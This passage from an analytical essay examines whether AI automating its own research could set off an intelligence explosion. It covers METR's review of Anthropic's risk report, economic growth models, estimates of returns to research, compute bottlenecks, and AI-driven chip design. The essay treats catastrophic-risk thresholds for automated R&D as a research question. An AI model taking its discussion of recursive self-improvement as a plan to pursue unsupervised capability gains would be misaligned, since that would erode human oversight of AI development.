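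In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra interprets METR's later assessment to mean that Anthropic had already met it.

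The second condition is easier to meet than it may seem, because AI need only be a plausible cause. The first compares the current pace with the past, which is different from asking how much slower research would be today without AI. Suppose the pace has doubled and 80% of the increase is due to AI. Without AI, the pace would then be 1.2 times the old one, so the research speed-up, meaning how many times faster progress runs than it would without AI, is

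2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

The same calculation gives about 1.2 if the pace has risen 1.3-fold, and about 2.1 if it has tripled. With this much uncertainty, an estimate of 1.97 is no evidence that Anthropic was still below the threshold.

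## Diminishing returns and scarce computing power

Even if AI has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, as METR estimated, the next doubling could take longer than the last. Premise 4 requires each improvement to speed up the search for further improvements at least as much as using up the easy ones slows it down. A fixed stock of chips also limits the software loop. More efficient software lets those chips run more AI researchers, but the researchers may have to wait for their experiments to finish.

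### Do gains pay for further gains?

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated self-improvement as an investment. An AI spends mental work on improving itself, and the return is an AI that can do more or better work. Like Turing, Yudkowsky started from an atomic pile, the one Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in it led to an average of 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled in strength every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had been enough on their own to bring the average to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends heavily on the delay between rounds.

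Self-improvement stalls if the returns are poor. In many search problems, each equal step forward multiplies the computing power needed, so w units of work might return only log w. With logarithms to base 10, a million units of work return 6. Adding those 6 to the million and starting again returns 6.000003, so the first round's gain adds almost nothing to the second round's return.

If the returns roughly cover the investment, AI raises the economy's growth rate without a sudden jump. The world economy is already full of clever people who reinvest what they produce, and it has grown at a fairly steady exponential rate for decades. A single AI would add little to it. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. Hanson still expected very fast change, with the world economy doubling in somewhere between a month and a year.

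Yudkowsky defended the case for an intelligence explosion with evidence from human evolution. The later big steps in our ancestors' intelligence did not take exponentially more evolution than the earlier ones. People have since invented farming, science and computers, but they have never been able to use these inventions to enlarge or speed up their own brains, whereas an AI could use its inventions to expand or speed up itself. Yudkowsky admitted that this version of the argument was very oversimplified. It is also weak evidence about engineering, because natural selection and research teams find improvements in very different ways.

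The central question is whether an increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The philosopher David Chalmers, quoted by Yudkowsky, calls the claim that it does the "proportionality thesis". If the thesis is true and the first gain is 10 points, every later gain is also 10. If each generation passes on only half its gain, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never exceeds 20. The thesis doesn't specify how long each gain takes. Equal gains produce steady progress if each takes a year, but an explosion if each takes half as long as the one before.

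David Thorstad, also a philosopher, argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect such growth to last. One of his main objections is that ideas get harder to find. The best-known evidence comes from the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, who calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

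This evidence is less damaging than it looks, because an 18-fold increase in research effort is only about four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times over the same period. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of density. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives about the same ratio for computing power per dollar. As ideas get harder to find, a research staff of fixed size will slow down, but a loop whose ability to do research is also growing may not.

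### The growth condition

An equation that economists use for ordinary technology makes this precise. Let S be the level of AI software, so that when S doubles, the same result takes half as much computing power. Let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of S = k × R^λ × S^(−β)

The growth rate is a percentage, such as 10% a month, and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because people working on a problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. At λ = 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the pace. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, a fixed research staff makes progress half as fast once S has quadrupled.

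The pace stays steady only if R^λ rises as fast as S^β, which happens when S doubles λ/β times each time R doubles. This ratio is the returns to research, r.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. When S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. Substituting S for R gives

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r exceeds 1, growth speeds up as S rises. If r is below 1, growth slows down. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. With β = 0.5 and a first doubling of 4 months, three values of λ give these results:

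| | λ = 0.6 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.5 (r = 1) | λ = 0.4 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 0.93 times as long | the same | 1.07 times as long |
| Fifth doubling | 3.0 months | 4 months | 5.3 months |
| First ten doublings together | 30 months | 40 months | 56 months |
| Next ten together | 15 months | 40 months | 111 months |

At r = 0.8, the loop slows down from the start but still completes ten doublings in under five years with no new chips, making the software about a thousand times as efficient. So r does not determine how fast progress is when AI first takes over the research. A loop that will slow down could start very fast, and for the first year or two it would be hard to distinguish from one that will keep accelerating.

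At r = 1.2, the total time for all future doublings is

4 / (1 − 0.933) ≈ 60 months

The formula therefore has the software reach an infinite level after five years, which is impossible.

The assumption that each gain helps the search immediately is the first to fail. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months. In the example, every doubling from the sixth onwards takes less time than that. Progress wouldn't stop, because a company could put several improvements into one training run or fine-tune a finished model. But the AI researchers would be using older software than the formula assumes, which would slow the acceleration.

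The formula also wrongly assumes that software can improve forever. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could become about 13 orders of magnitude more efficient, or double in efficiency about 43 times, before it reaches physical limits. At r = 1.2, it would reach them in month 57, three months before the formula reaches infinity, and the last doubling would take less than a week. The estimate of the limit is very rough, but the date hardly depends on it because the last doublings happen so quickly. By the same estimate, this much software progress would equal about four jumps in ability as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

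Acceleration could also end well before any such limit. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt" and describe two ways that one could end. AI may improve only some of the necessary algorithms, so that the others limit overall progress, as in Amdahl's law. Or there may be little room for improvement. For example, code that already gets half of a chip's possible performance can't become more than twice as fast.

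### Estimates of r

When software and research inputs have both been growing at steady rates, r is one rate divided by the other:

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Cunningham's team assumed that software efficiency had tripled each year and that research staff and computing power for experiments had each tripled too. This gives

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

which is exactly on the threshold. The logarithms convert yearly multiples into growth rates.

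Other measurements of software efficiency give very different results. The table lists the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, along with a sixfold gain from Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The last column shows the value of r if inputs tripled each year. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

| Measurement | Yearly gain in efficiency | r |
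|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, a widely used estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, low estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| Trend in benchmark scores, Epoch AI | 6 times | 1.6 |
| All stages of training, high estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

The higher values may be overestimates, because inputs have probably also been growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

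Published estimates are just as uncertain. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite work by Epoch AI's researchers that puts r between 0.8 and 3.5 across several kinds of AI software. They also cite Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes kinds of progress other than efficiency. More recently, Ho and Whitfill found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Most of the central estimates are above 1, but the wider ranges extend below it. Davidson and colleagues estimate a chance of about 50% that the software loop would accelerate by itself.

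Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies, one led by Ege Erdil at Epoch AI and the other by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. Both estimated that software progress would slow down if research effort stayed constant. Thorstad is therefore right that ideas get harder to find in AI too. The dispute is about whether AI labour can grow fast enough to make up for this.

Historical data may also overstate r for a loop with a fixed stock of chips, because many new algorithms help large models more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a design that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a much larger one 4 times as efficient. A company that discovers the design and then scales up its training will record the fourfold gain, but it would have gained only 10% if its stock of chips had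 stayed fixed.

Davidson thinks this bias is small, because companies probably compare each new model with one from a few months earlier, and training runs don't grow that much in between. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company triples its training compute in a year, and its new algorithms appear to be about 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones at the new scale, but only 2.5 times at the old scale. Correcting for this would lower r by about a quarter. The example isn't evidence of the bias's true size, but estimates of r are so close to the threshold of 1 that even a modest bias matters. Lowering an r of 1.2 by a quarter would bring it down to 0.9.

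### The strength of the loop today

The growth condition assumes that AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, research effort does not rise in proportion to S. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this stage by assuming that each software advance makes AI cheaper to use on the tasks it can already do and reduces the share of tasks only people can do. Research needs all of these tasks, so the share that AI can do has to keep growing.

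Cunningham's team tried to measure how strong the loop is at this stage. In their model, progress accelerates if

returns to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI ability > 1

Ability is measured by Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If r is 1, progress keeps a steady pace only if a 4.5-point gain also doubles research effort, which means raising it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to keep that pace, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

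The best available figures suggest a smaller effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to programmers was not clearly above zero. Cunningham and colleagues took the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026 and spread it over the 16 points:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% per point. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency increases research effort only about 1.5 times, and the loop slows down.

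This calculation has errors in both directions. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it measures people's productivity, which is only one of the inputs to research. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect has been growing. If, for instance, productivity rose 1.5-fold over the first ten points and then rose to fourfold over the last six, the recent increase would be about 18% per point, above the 15% threshold. The threshold also depends on r. If r is 1.6, as Epoch AI's sixfold gain implies, the threshold falls to about 9%, and the loop would already be close to sustaining itself.

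Two of the economists who wrote the paper work at METR. In a July note, METR (2026) described the calibration as very loose and a first draft. The note lists reasons why an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and of computing power for experiments. METR concludes that the evidence for these reasons is not overwhelming, and that a long, rapid acceleration remains possible.

Some direct evidence of diminishing returns comes from agents that try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors' labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. An agent found its first improvements much more cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that picks the low fruit quickly but gathers very little more with extra hours. The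 agent's result comes from a single run and shows the returns to spending more on the same agent. A better agent might find improvements that this one could not, and the software loop depends on a supply of better agents.

### When experiments run short

Even if AI could supply unlimited research labour, the labour would still need chips on which to test its ideas. Let K be the computing power available for experiments and L the amount of research labour, each with a starting value of 1. One possible relation is

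output = (0.5 × K^(−1) + 0.5 × L^(−1))^(−1)

With K fixed at 1, doubling the labour raises output by a third, to 1 / (0.5 + 0.25) ≈ 1.33. As L grows without limit, its term approaches zero and output approaches 1 / 0.5 = 2, so adding researchers alone could never more than double the pace of research.

How strict this limit is depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other. It is 0.5 in the formula above. At 1, output is the square root of K × L, the assumption that Cotra used to work backwards from METR's estimate. The table shows output with K fixed at 1:

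| Research labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The three cases are almost the same in the first row, where a company that doubles its research labour gains 33% to 46%. Its records would be too noisy to show which case applied. With 100 times the labour, the cases differ by a factor of 15.

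Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for the growth condition when the chips stay fixed:

- If the elasticity is above 1, the software loop explodes when r exceeds 1, as before.
- If it is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's share of the research. With equal shares, r must be above 2.
- If it is below 1, no value of r is enough. Research effort has a ceiling, while ideas keep getting harder to find. An explosion would require ideas to get easier to find, and in that case human researchers could produce one without AI.

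Redwood Research's essay on the fourfold productivity gain used an elasticity of 1 and a labour share of 0.55. With those values, r has to exceed about 1.8, and only the highest of the six values in the table of estimates does. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 counts only cognitive work as an input, so its threshold is still 1.

A similar model affects how much of the recent acceleration should count as evidence for the software loop. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers get faster has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. In Cotra's model, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine times the labour if computing power is fixed, but only three times if computing power also triples. Allowing for growth in computing power, Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration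 below 50%, compared with METR's 80%. The rest would come from extra chips, which a software loop running on a fixed stock would not have.

### One dataset and two answers

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure the elasticity. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, one for each company and year. Over this period computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a 1% change in relative prices leads companies to change their ratio of computing power to staff by more than 1%, they are treating the two as substitutes.

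When Whitfill and Wu measured computing power in raw operations, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion. They then measured computing power by the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. These models grew so quickly that each full-size experiment became more expensive even as operations got cheaper. On this measure, the estimate was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

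Neither estimate is robust. The raw-operations figure fell below the threshold, to 0.89, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently. Both estimates also depend on their guess, based on a press report about OpenAI, that every company had always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models. Under that assumption, the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, so the data contain almost no information about what happens when it does. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024, and final training runs only 10%.

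Companies could measure the elasticity far better than outsiders can. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, using AI labour to make the experiment cheaper. A simpler method would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents another model, which rules out a software explosion. In this model, algorithmic progress depends on investment in computing power, so it slows when growth in computing power slows. The length of task that AI can complete has risen exponentially since 2019 along with computing power, which is consistent with the model. But because the two have risen together, we can't tell from this trend whether task length would keep rising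 if computing power stopped growing.

### Cheaper experiments

The main reply to the computing limit is that better researchers can learn more from the same chips. They could choose more promising experiments, stop failures early and test ideas on small models. Whitfill and Wu put the last of these into their formula for the number of useful experiments:

experiments = x × computing power for research / computing power for one full-size training run

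If researchers can predict the behaviour of a full-size model from one a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000.

Anthropic's recent disclosures give this reply some support. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Full-size experiments take less computing power when training runs are smaller. Chips that can perform 10²⁷ operations in a year could run ten experiments of 10²⁶ operations each, or a hundred of 10²⁵.

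Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because a company may use a huge number of experiments to find an algorithm that makes the final training run small. The size of the final run is therefore weak evidence of how much researchers need the chips they use for experiments.

For the loop to keep accelerating, the computing power needed per experiment also has to keep falling. A one-off improvement in x raises the limit on research effort but doesn't remove it, and Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed x, however large, leaves the conditions for an explosion unchanged. Better judgement about which experiments to run has a similar limit. If one experiment in twenty now leads to an improvement, researchers who always chose correctly would find twenty times as many improvements with the same chips. After that, better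 judgement could help only by leading them to bigger improvements.

Small experiments can also be misleading. In Davidson's example, a design worth a factor of four at full size would show a gain of only 10% in a test on a small model. Some algorithms that help large models make small ones worse, so a researcher who relied on small tests would reject them. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which, beyond a certain point, better algorithms are useless without more training compute. AI's abilities would then stop growing at that point if the stock of chips were fixed.

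They also give a reason to doubt that this case is realistic. Companies may have found so many algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. A company that did not expect more chips would look for algorithms that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many such algorithms exist, because the companies with the most researchers have had little reason to look for them.

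## AI in chip design

Premise 5 extends the argument to hardware: AI designs better chips, which run better AI, which then designs better chips. A chip design is a set of files until it goes to the factory, so an agent can copy and edit it like any other code. But while an agent that edits its own harness can run the new version the same day, nobody can run a new chip until a factory has made it. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) estimates that bringing a leading-edge chip to market takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months and costs well over $400 million. Almost every trial therefore has to use a substitute for the chip.

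### From specification to tape-out

The company Verkor built Design Conductor, a group of language-model agents that works through the whole chip design process. One of its early projects was designing a small processor called VerCore.

A specification states what a chip must do and sets limits on its speed, size and power use. People still write most specifications. VerCore's was 219 words long and called for a simple processor with a clock rate of 1.6 GHz that averaged no more than 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. No program can check whether a specification describes the right chip. When Krishna and colleagues left out the line about cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes designed a much slower processor.

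The next step is to write the circuit description, called register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which defines the values the chip stores and how they change at each tick of the clock. Language models can write RTL, but they sometimes treat it as ordinary software, in which lines run one after another, even though all parts of a circuit operate at once. Design Conductor once wrongly reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would make the circuit faster. The test at this step is a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to a simulated part of the chip and checks the outputs.

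Verification checks whether the complete description meets the specification, and it often takes more than half of the total spending. Design Conductor ran programs on a simulated VerCore and on Spike, which simulates a correct processor of the same type, and compared the results. In one case, VerCore wrote a value to the wrong place, and the agent traced the error to a jump. The processor had already fetched the instruction just after the jump and should have discarded it.

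Synthesis software then turns the description into a network of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits. Placement software decides where each cell goes, and routing software draws the wires between them. Conventional programs have done all this for decades, so an agent mostly chooses their settings and rewrites the RTL when the result is too slow. The agent has good tests for its work, because one program adds up the delays along every signal path and another checks the layout against the factory's geometric rules. Design Conductor laid out several versions of VerCore and compared them. The whole job took 12 hours, and the best version ran at 1.48 GHz, a little short of the target, with performance similar to that of a cheap Intel processor from 2011.

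The last step is tape-out, when the company sends the finished design to the factory. People decide whether to tape out, because a mistake is very expensive afterwards. VerCore was never taped out. Its layout uses ASAP7, a realistic model of a manufacturing process that universities use for research but no factory runs.

### What simulation and proof miss

Simulation is slow. If a simulator runs 1,000 clock cycles a second on a large design, simulating one second of a 1 GHz chip's operation takes a million seconds, or about 12 days. Engineers can therefore simulate only a tiny part of what the chip will do in use.

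*Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes a later version of the system, which ran into this limit. It designed VerTQ, an accelerator that compresses a language model's working memory, but the available servers could only simulate it on a text of 64 tokens. A useful test might have 32,000. The same system designed a circuit for adding two 32-bit numbers and tried it on 918,000 pairs. Checking all 2⁶⁴ possible pairs at a billion a second would take almost 600 years.

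A rare error can easily survive random tests. In 1994, customers discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to about one in nine billion random divisions, because a table in the chip had five missing entries. The fault cost Intel $475 million. Testing 918,000 random divisions would have had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it.

Formal checking avoids this problem by treating the circuit as a set of logical statements and proving that a property holds for every possible input. It works best for showing that two versions of a circuit do the same thing, so it is a good test for an AI that rewrites an existing circuit, where the old version defines the right answer. For a new design, someone has to write down the properties to prove, and any property that nobody thought of goes unchecked. Proofs also become harder as circuits grow, since a circuit that stores just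 300 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Comparing a design with its reference software does not always show whether the design is correct. VerTQ used less precise arithmetic than its reference software to save space, so its answers differed slightly. Design Conductor had to trace each difference to its cause. Most were acceptable, but one came from a fault in the circuit that calculates exponentials.

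Neither method tests the physical chip. Timing reports depend on the factory's estimates of how fast its transistors will be, and heat or electrical noise may cause faults that a logical model leaves out. A partial remedy is an FPGA, a chip whose circuits an engineer can rearrange after manufacture. It runs a design on real hardware, though more slowly than a finished chip would. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), people set the goals and agents did the detailed design of a series of processors. The agents recorded 115 simulations, 40 designs laid out for an FPGA and only 4 runs on the FPGA itself. More realistic tests take more resources, so fewer designs get them.

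Even together, these substitutes miss many errors. In a 2024 survey by Wilson Research Group for Siemens, only 14% of chip projects got a working product from their first tape-out. A loop that picks designs by their simulated scores will also tend to favour those that benefit from the simulator's errors, just as a loop that picks agents by benchmark scores favours those that scored well by luck. The manufactured chip serves as the held-out test, but making it takes months and can cost tens of millions of dollars. For the newest processes, the masks alone (the stencils for printing the circuit) cost over $30 million.

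### AlphaEvolve: one system at several layers

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) introduced as a general system for evolving programs, has worked on software and chip circuits alike. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It draws a program from a database of earlier versions, along with a few other good ones for inspiration.
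2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt.
3. Google's Gemini models propose edits. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a slower, stronger one supplies fewer and better ones.
4. The scoring function runs the edited program, usually with cheap tests first, and the result goes into the database.

AlphaEvolve resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it edits other programs rather than its own harness. It needs a score that a computer can calculate, and Google had several tasks that could be scored this way.

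AlphaEvolve found a short formula for deciding which machine in Google's data centres should get each job. The choice matters because a machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors that no new job can use. Google tested the formula in a simulator on past workloads, put it into use, and found that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.

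AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for multiplying matrices, which Gemini's training uses heavily, by 23%. Total training time fell by 1%. From these two figures, the kernel must have accounted for only about 5% of training:

0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.05

This result feeds back into AlphaEvolve, because the kernel helps train the models that propose its edits. But a 1% saving on a 100-day training run brings the next model only one day sooner, and Google would have to find many more such savings to sustain the feedback loop.

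AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the TPU, Google's own AI chip. Engineers confirmed that the circuit still gave the right answers and added the change to the design of an upcoming generation. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in the accompanying technical paper that the synthesis software independently found the same saving. The experiment showed that a language model could correctly improve an expert's circuit, but the chip was no better than it would have been without AlphaEvolve.

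Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that Google now regularly uses the AlphaEvolve system in TPU design. In two days, the system found better rules for what a cache, a small fast memory, should discard, while an earlier human effort took months. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described another of its circuits as counterintuitive but so efficient that Google built it into the next TPU. Google does not say how much the circuit saves, so it is hard to compare with the 2025 result. AlphaEvolve has also been generally available to Google Cloud customers since July 2026, according to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (2025).

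### The AlphaChip dispute

The best-known and most disputed claim about AI in chip design concerns the placement of macros. These are large blocks, mostly memory, that share the chip with millions of small cells. Their positions largely determine the length of the wires, and long wires slow the chip down and use more power. A thousand objects can be arranged in a thousand positions in more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ ways, so no program can try them all.

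*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Nature, 2021), by Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google, describes a reinforcement learning agent for laying out chip blocks. The agent placed the macros one at a time, conventional software filled in the cells, and the agent received a score based on estimated wire length and crowding. The agent trained on older chip blocks before it worked on new ones. The team reported that in under six hours the agent produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts in power, performance and area, and that Google had used it for a TPU.

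Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), of the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the missing parts of Google's published code and tested it on public designs. Simulated annealing, an old method based on random swaps, and a commercial tool both generally did better than Google's method. They also found that Google's code started with rough positions from another commercial program, which may have contributed to its results. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at Synopsys, which sells competing software, published a harsher critique that questioned the original comparisons and criticised the lack of public data. In September 2023, Nature attached a note to Google's paper warning readers that its claims were in question, and Kahng retracted a favourable commentary he had written for the journal.

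Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego team had not let the agent practise on other designs first, had used one-twentieth as many processes to gather experience and half as many graphics chips, and had stopped training too early. The test designs also used older manufacturing technology. They said that removing the commercial program's starting positions made no difference to their own results. These are serious objections, since practice on earlier blocks was central to the method. But the TPU blocks Google's agent practised on are secret, so outsiders could not repeat that practice exactly.

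Nature reviewed the paper again, removed its warning in September 2024 and published an addendum with more detail about the method. Google released a trained version of the agent and named it AlphaChip. It also reported that AlphaChip had gone from placing 10 TPU blocks to placing 25 over three generations, with wires 3.2% to 6.2% shorter than in human experts' layouts. The San Diego group published an updated assessment in 2025 that gave the agent prior practice and used more modern chip technology, and it again found no advantage over well-tuned annealing.

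Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its layouts are adequate for real products. The claim that it beats human experts depends on Google's private comparisons, and public tests do not support the stronger claim that it beats the best conventional software. Even if Google is right on every point, shortening wires by 6% is a modest improvement, and placement is one of many steps in chip design.

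### How much of a real chip has AI designed?

Design Conductor's second version did far more of the design process than AlphaChip. For VerTQ, people supplied a page of instructions, the paper describing the compression method and some existing software. Over 80 hours, the agents chose an architecture, wrote and tested the circuits, and laid them out for an FPGA. The design has 5,129 arithmetic units. Verification and getting signals to arrive on time took the most work, much as they do for human teams. Krishna and colleagues found that human review had become the main bottleneck.

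OpenAI has applied its models to small parts of a large commercial chip, Jalapeño, its first for inference, the running of finished models. 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's technical results, says that models OpenAI began using on the design in early 2025 reworked a multiplier so that it took up 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. Such changes reduced the area of the standard cells by about 13% in one kind of computing unit and 10% in another. Engineers confirmed the improvements when they tested the first samples of the chip.

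OpenAI's models then rewrote circuit descriptions for the chip company AMD. They improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14% in expert-optimised parts of an upcoming flagship graphics chip. OpenAI equates this to a year of normal design progress in less than five months. AMD included some of the changes in designs it recently sent to the factory and plans to use others later. Gains for an upcoming AMD processor were below 10%. The 14% is the best result for individual blocks, although *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) makes it sound like a gain for the whole chip. If those blocks use a fifth of a chip's power, cutting their power by 14% saves less than 3% overall.

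OpenAI's *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (2026) also covers tests in which its models improved open-source processor cores and designed one from a specification. Chips with AI-written circuits had been manufactured earlier. NYU Tandon, an engineering school, describes QTcore-C1, a small chip that researchers led by Hammond Pearce designed in conversation with GPT-4.

| Design | What AI did | Most realistic test so far |
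|---|---|---|
| VerCore | The whole design, from 219 words | Simulation and a layout for a fictional process |
| VerTQ | The whole design, from a page of instructions | Simulation and a layout for an FPGA |
| QTcore-C1 | Much of a small design, in conversation with a person | Manufactured chip |
| AMD graphics chip | Rewrote parts of an existing design | Some changes sent to the factory |
| Jalapeño | Improved arithmetic circuits and sped up other design work | Samples running models in the laboratory |
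| Google's TPUs | Placed some blocks and improved some circuits | Chips at work in data centres |

AI has improved parts of large chips that have been manufactured, but people directed those designs. The agents that did nearly all the design work have so far produced designs that exist only on a computer, partly because there has not been time to manufacture a chip since Verkor published its results in March and May 2026. Nobody yet knows how many faults manufacturing would reveal in an agent's complete design.

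### From better chips to better models

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that working samples of the chip do 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at full load as Nvidia's GB200 or GB300, depending on the AI model and based on each chip's rated power. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, points out that the test did not use the newest open models, which are harder to get working on a new chip. Jon Peddie Research puts Jalapeño's total cost of ownership at about the same as that of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips.

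AI probably accounts for only a small part of this efficiency. People designed Jalapeño only for language models, with short paths for data, and smaller multipliers can't account for most of a 1.5-fold gain. OpenAI also used AI to write kernels for the finished chip. For selected parts of one model, these ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions written by human experts. This speedup is part of the software loop because it didn't require a new chip.

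Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not design the chip for training new models and still depends heavily on Nvidia. The chip can therefore help produce new models only indirectly. Cheaper inference lets a company run more AI models as researchers. It also helps with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at each task. Using Jalapeño for inference could also free other chips for training.

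Goldie and Mirhoseini left Google and founded Ricursive Intelligence. The Star's *Silicon Valley wants to build AI that can improve AI* (2026) describes their plan to have AI design better chips, use those chips to produce better AI, and repeat the process. The company launched in December 2025 and had raised $335 million by January. Peddie, in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*, reports that it was then worth $4 billion, had fewer than ten employees, and aimed to cut chip design time from years to weeks. The founders' main evidence is AlphaChip, which supports one step of the plan but provides little evidence about the others.

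Ricursive also wants to make chip design cheap enough that any company can order its own chips. *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*, by Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, estimates that a design for a 3-nanometre process costs $600 million to $650 million and that labour makes up 50% to 70% of design costs. If labour is 60% and AI replaces all of it at no cost, the cost of a design would fall by a factor of 2.5. A company could then afford chips for narrower purposes, perhaps one for each kind of model, and specialised chips can be much more efficient than general ones. This may matter more than a 10% improvement to a multiplier, a circuit that people have been improving for decades.

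For now, AI-assisted chip design yields smaller gains per round than software does. Suppose AI makes each new chip 14% more efficient than it would otherwise have been, which is a generous reading of the AMD result. If a chip generation takes about 13 months, software whose efficiency triples each year would become more than three times as efficient in that time. Chips have improved greatly over the decades, but mostly because transistors shrank, so this history is weak evidence that better design alone can keep improving chips at that rate.

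### Where the months go

Suppose a new chip takes 24 months, of which 12 are design and 12 are everything after tape-out. If AI makes design ten times as fast, the total is

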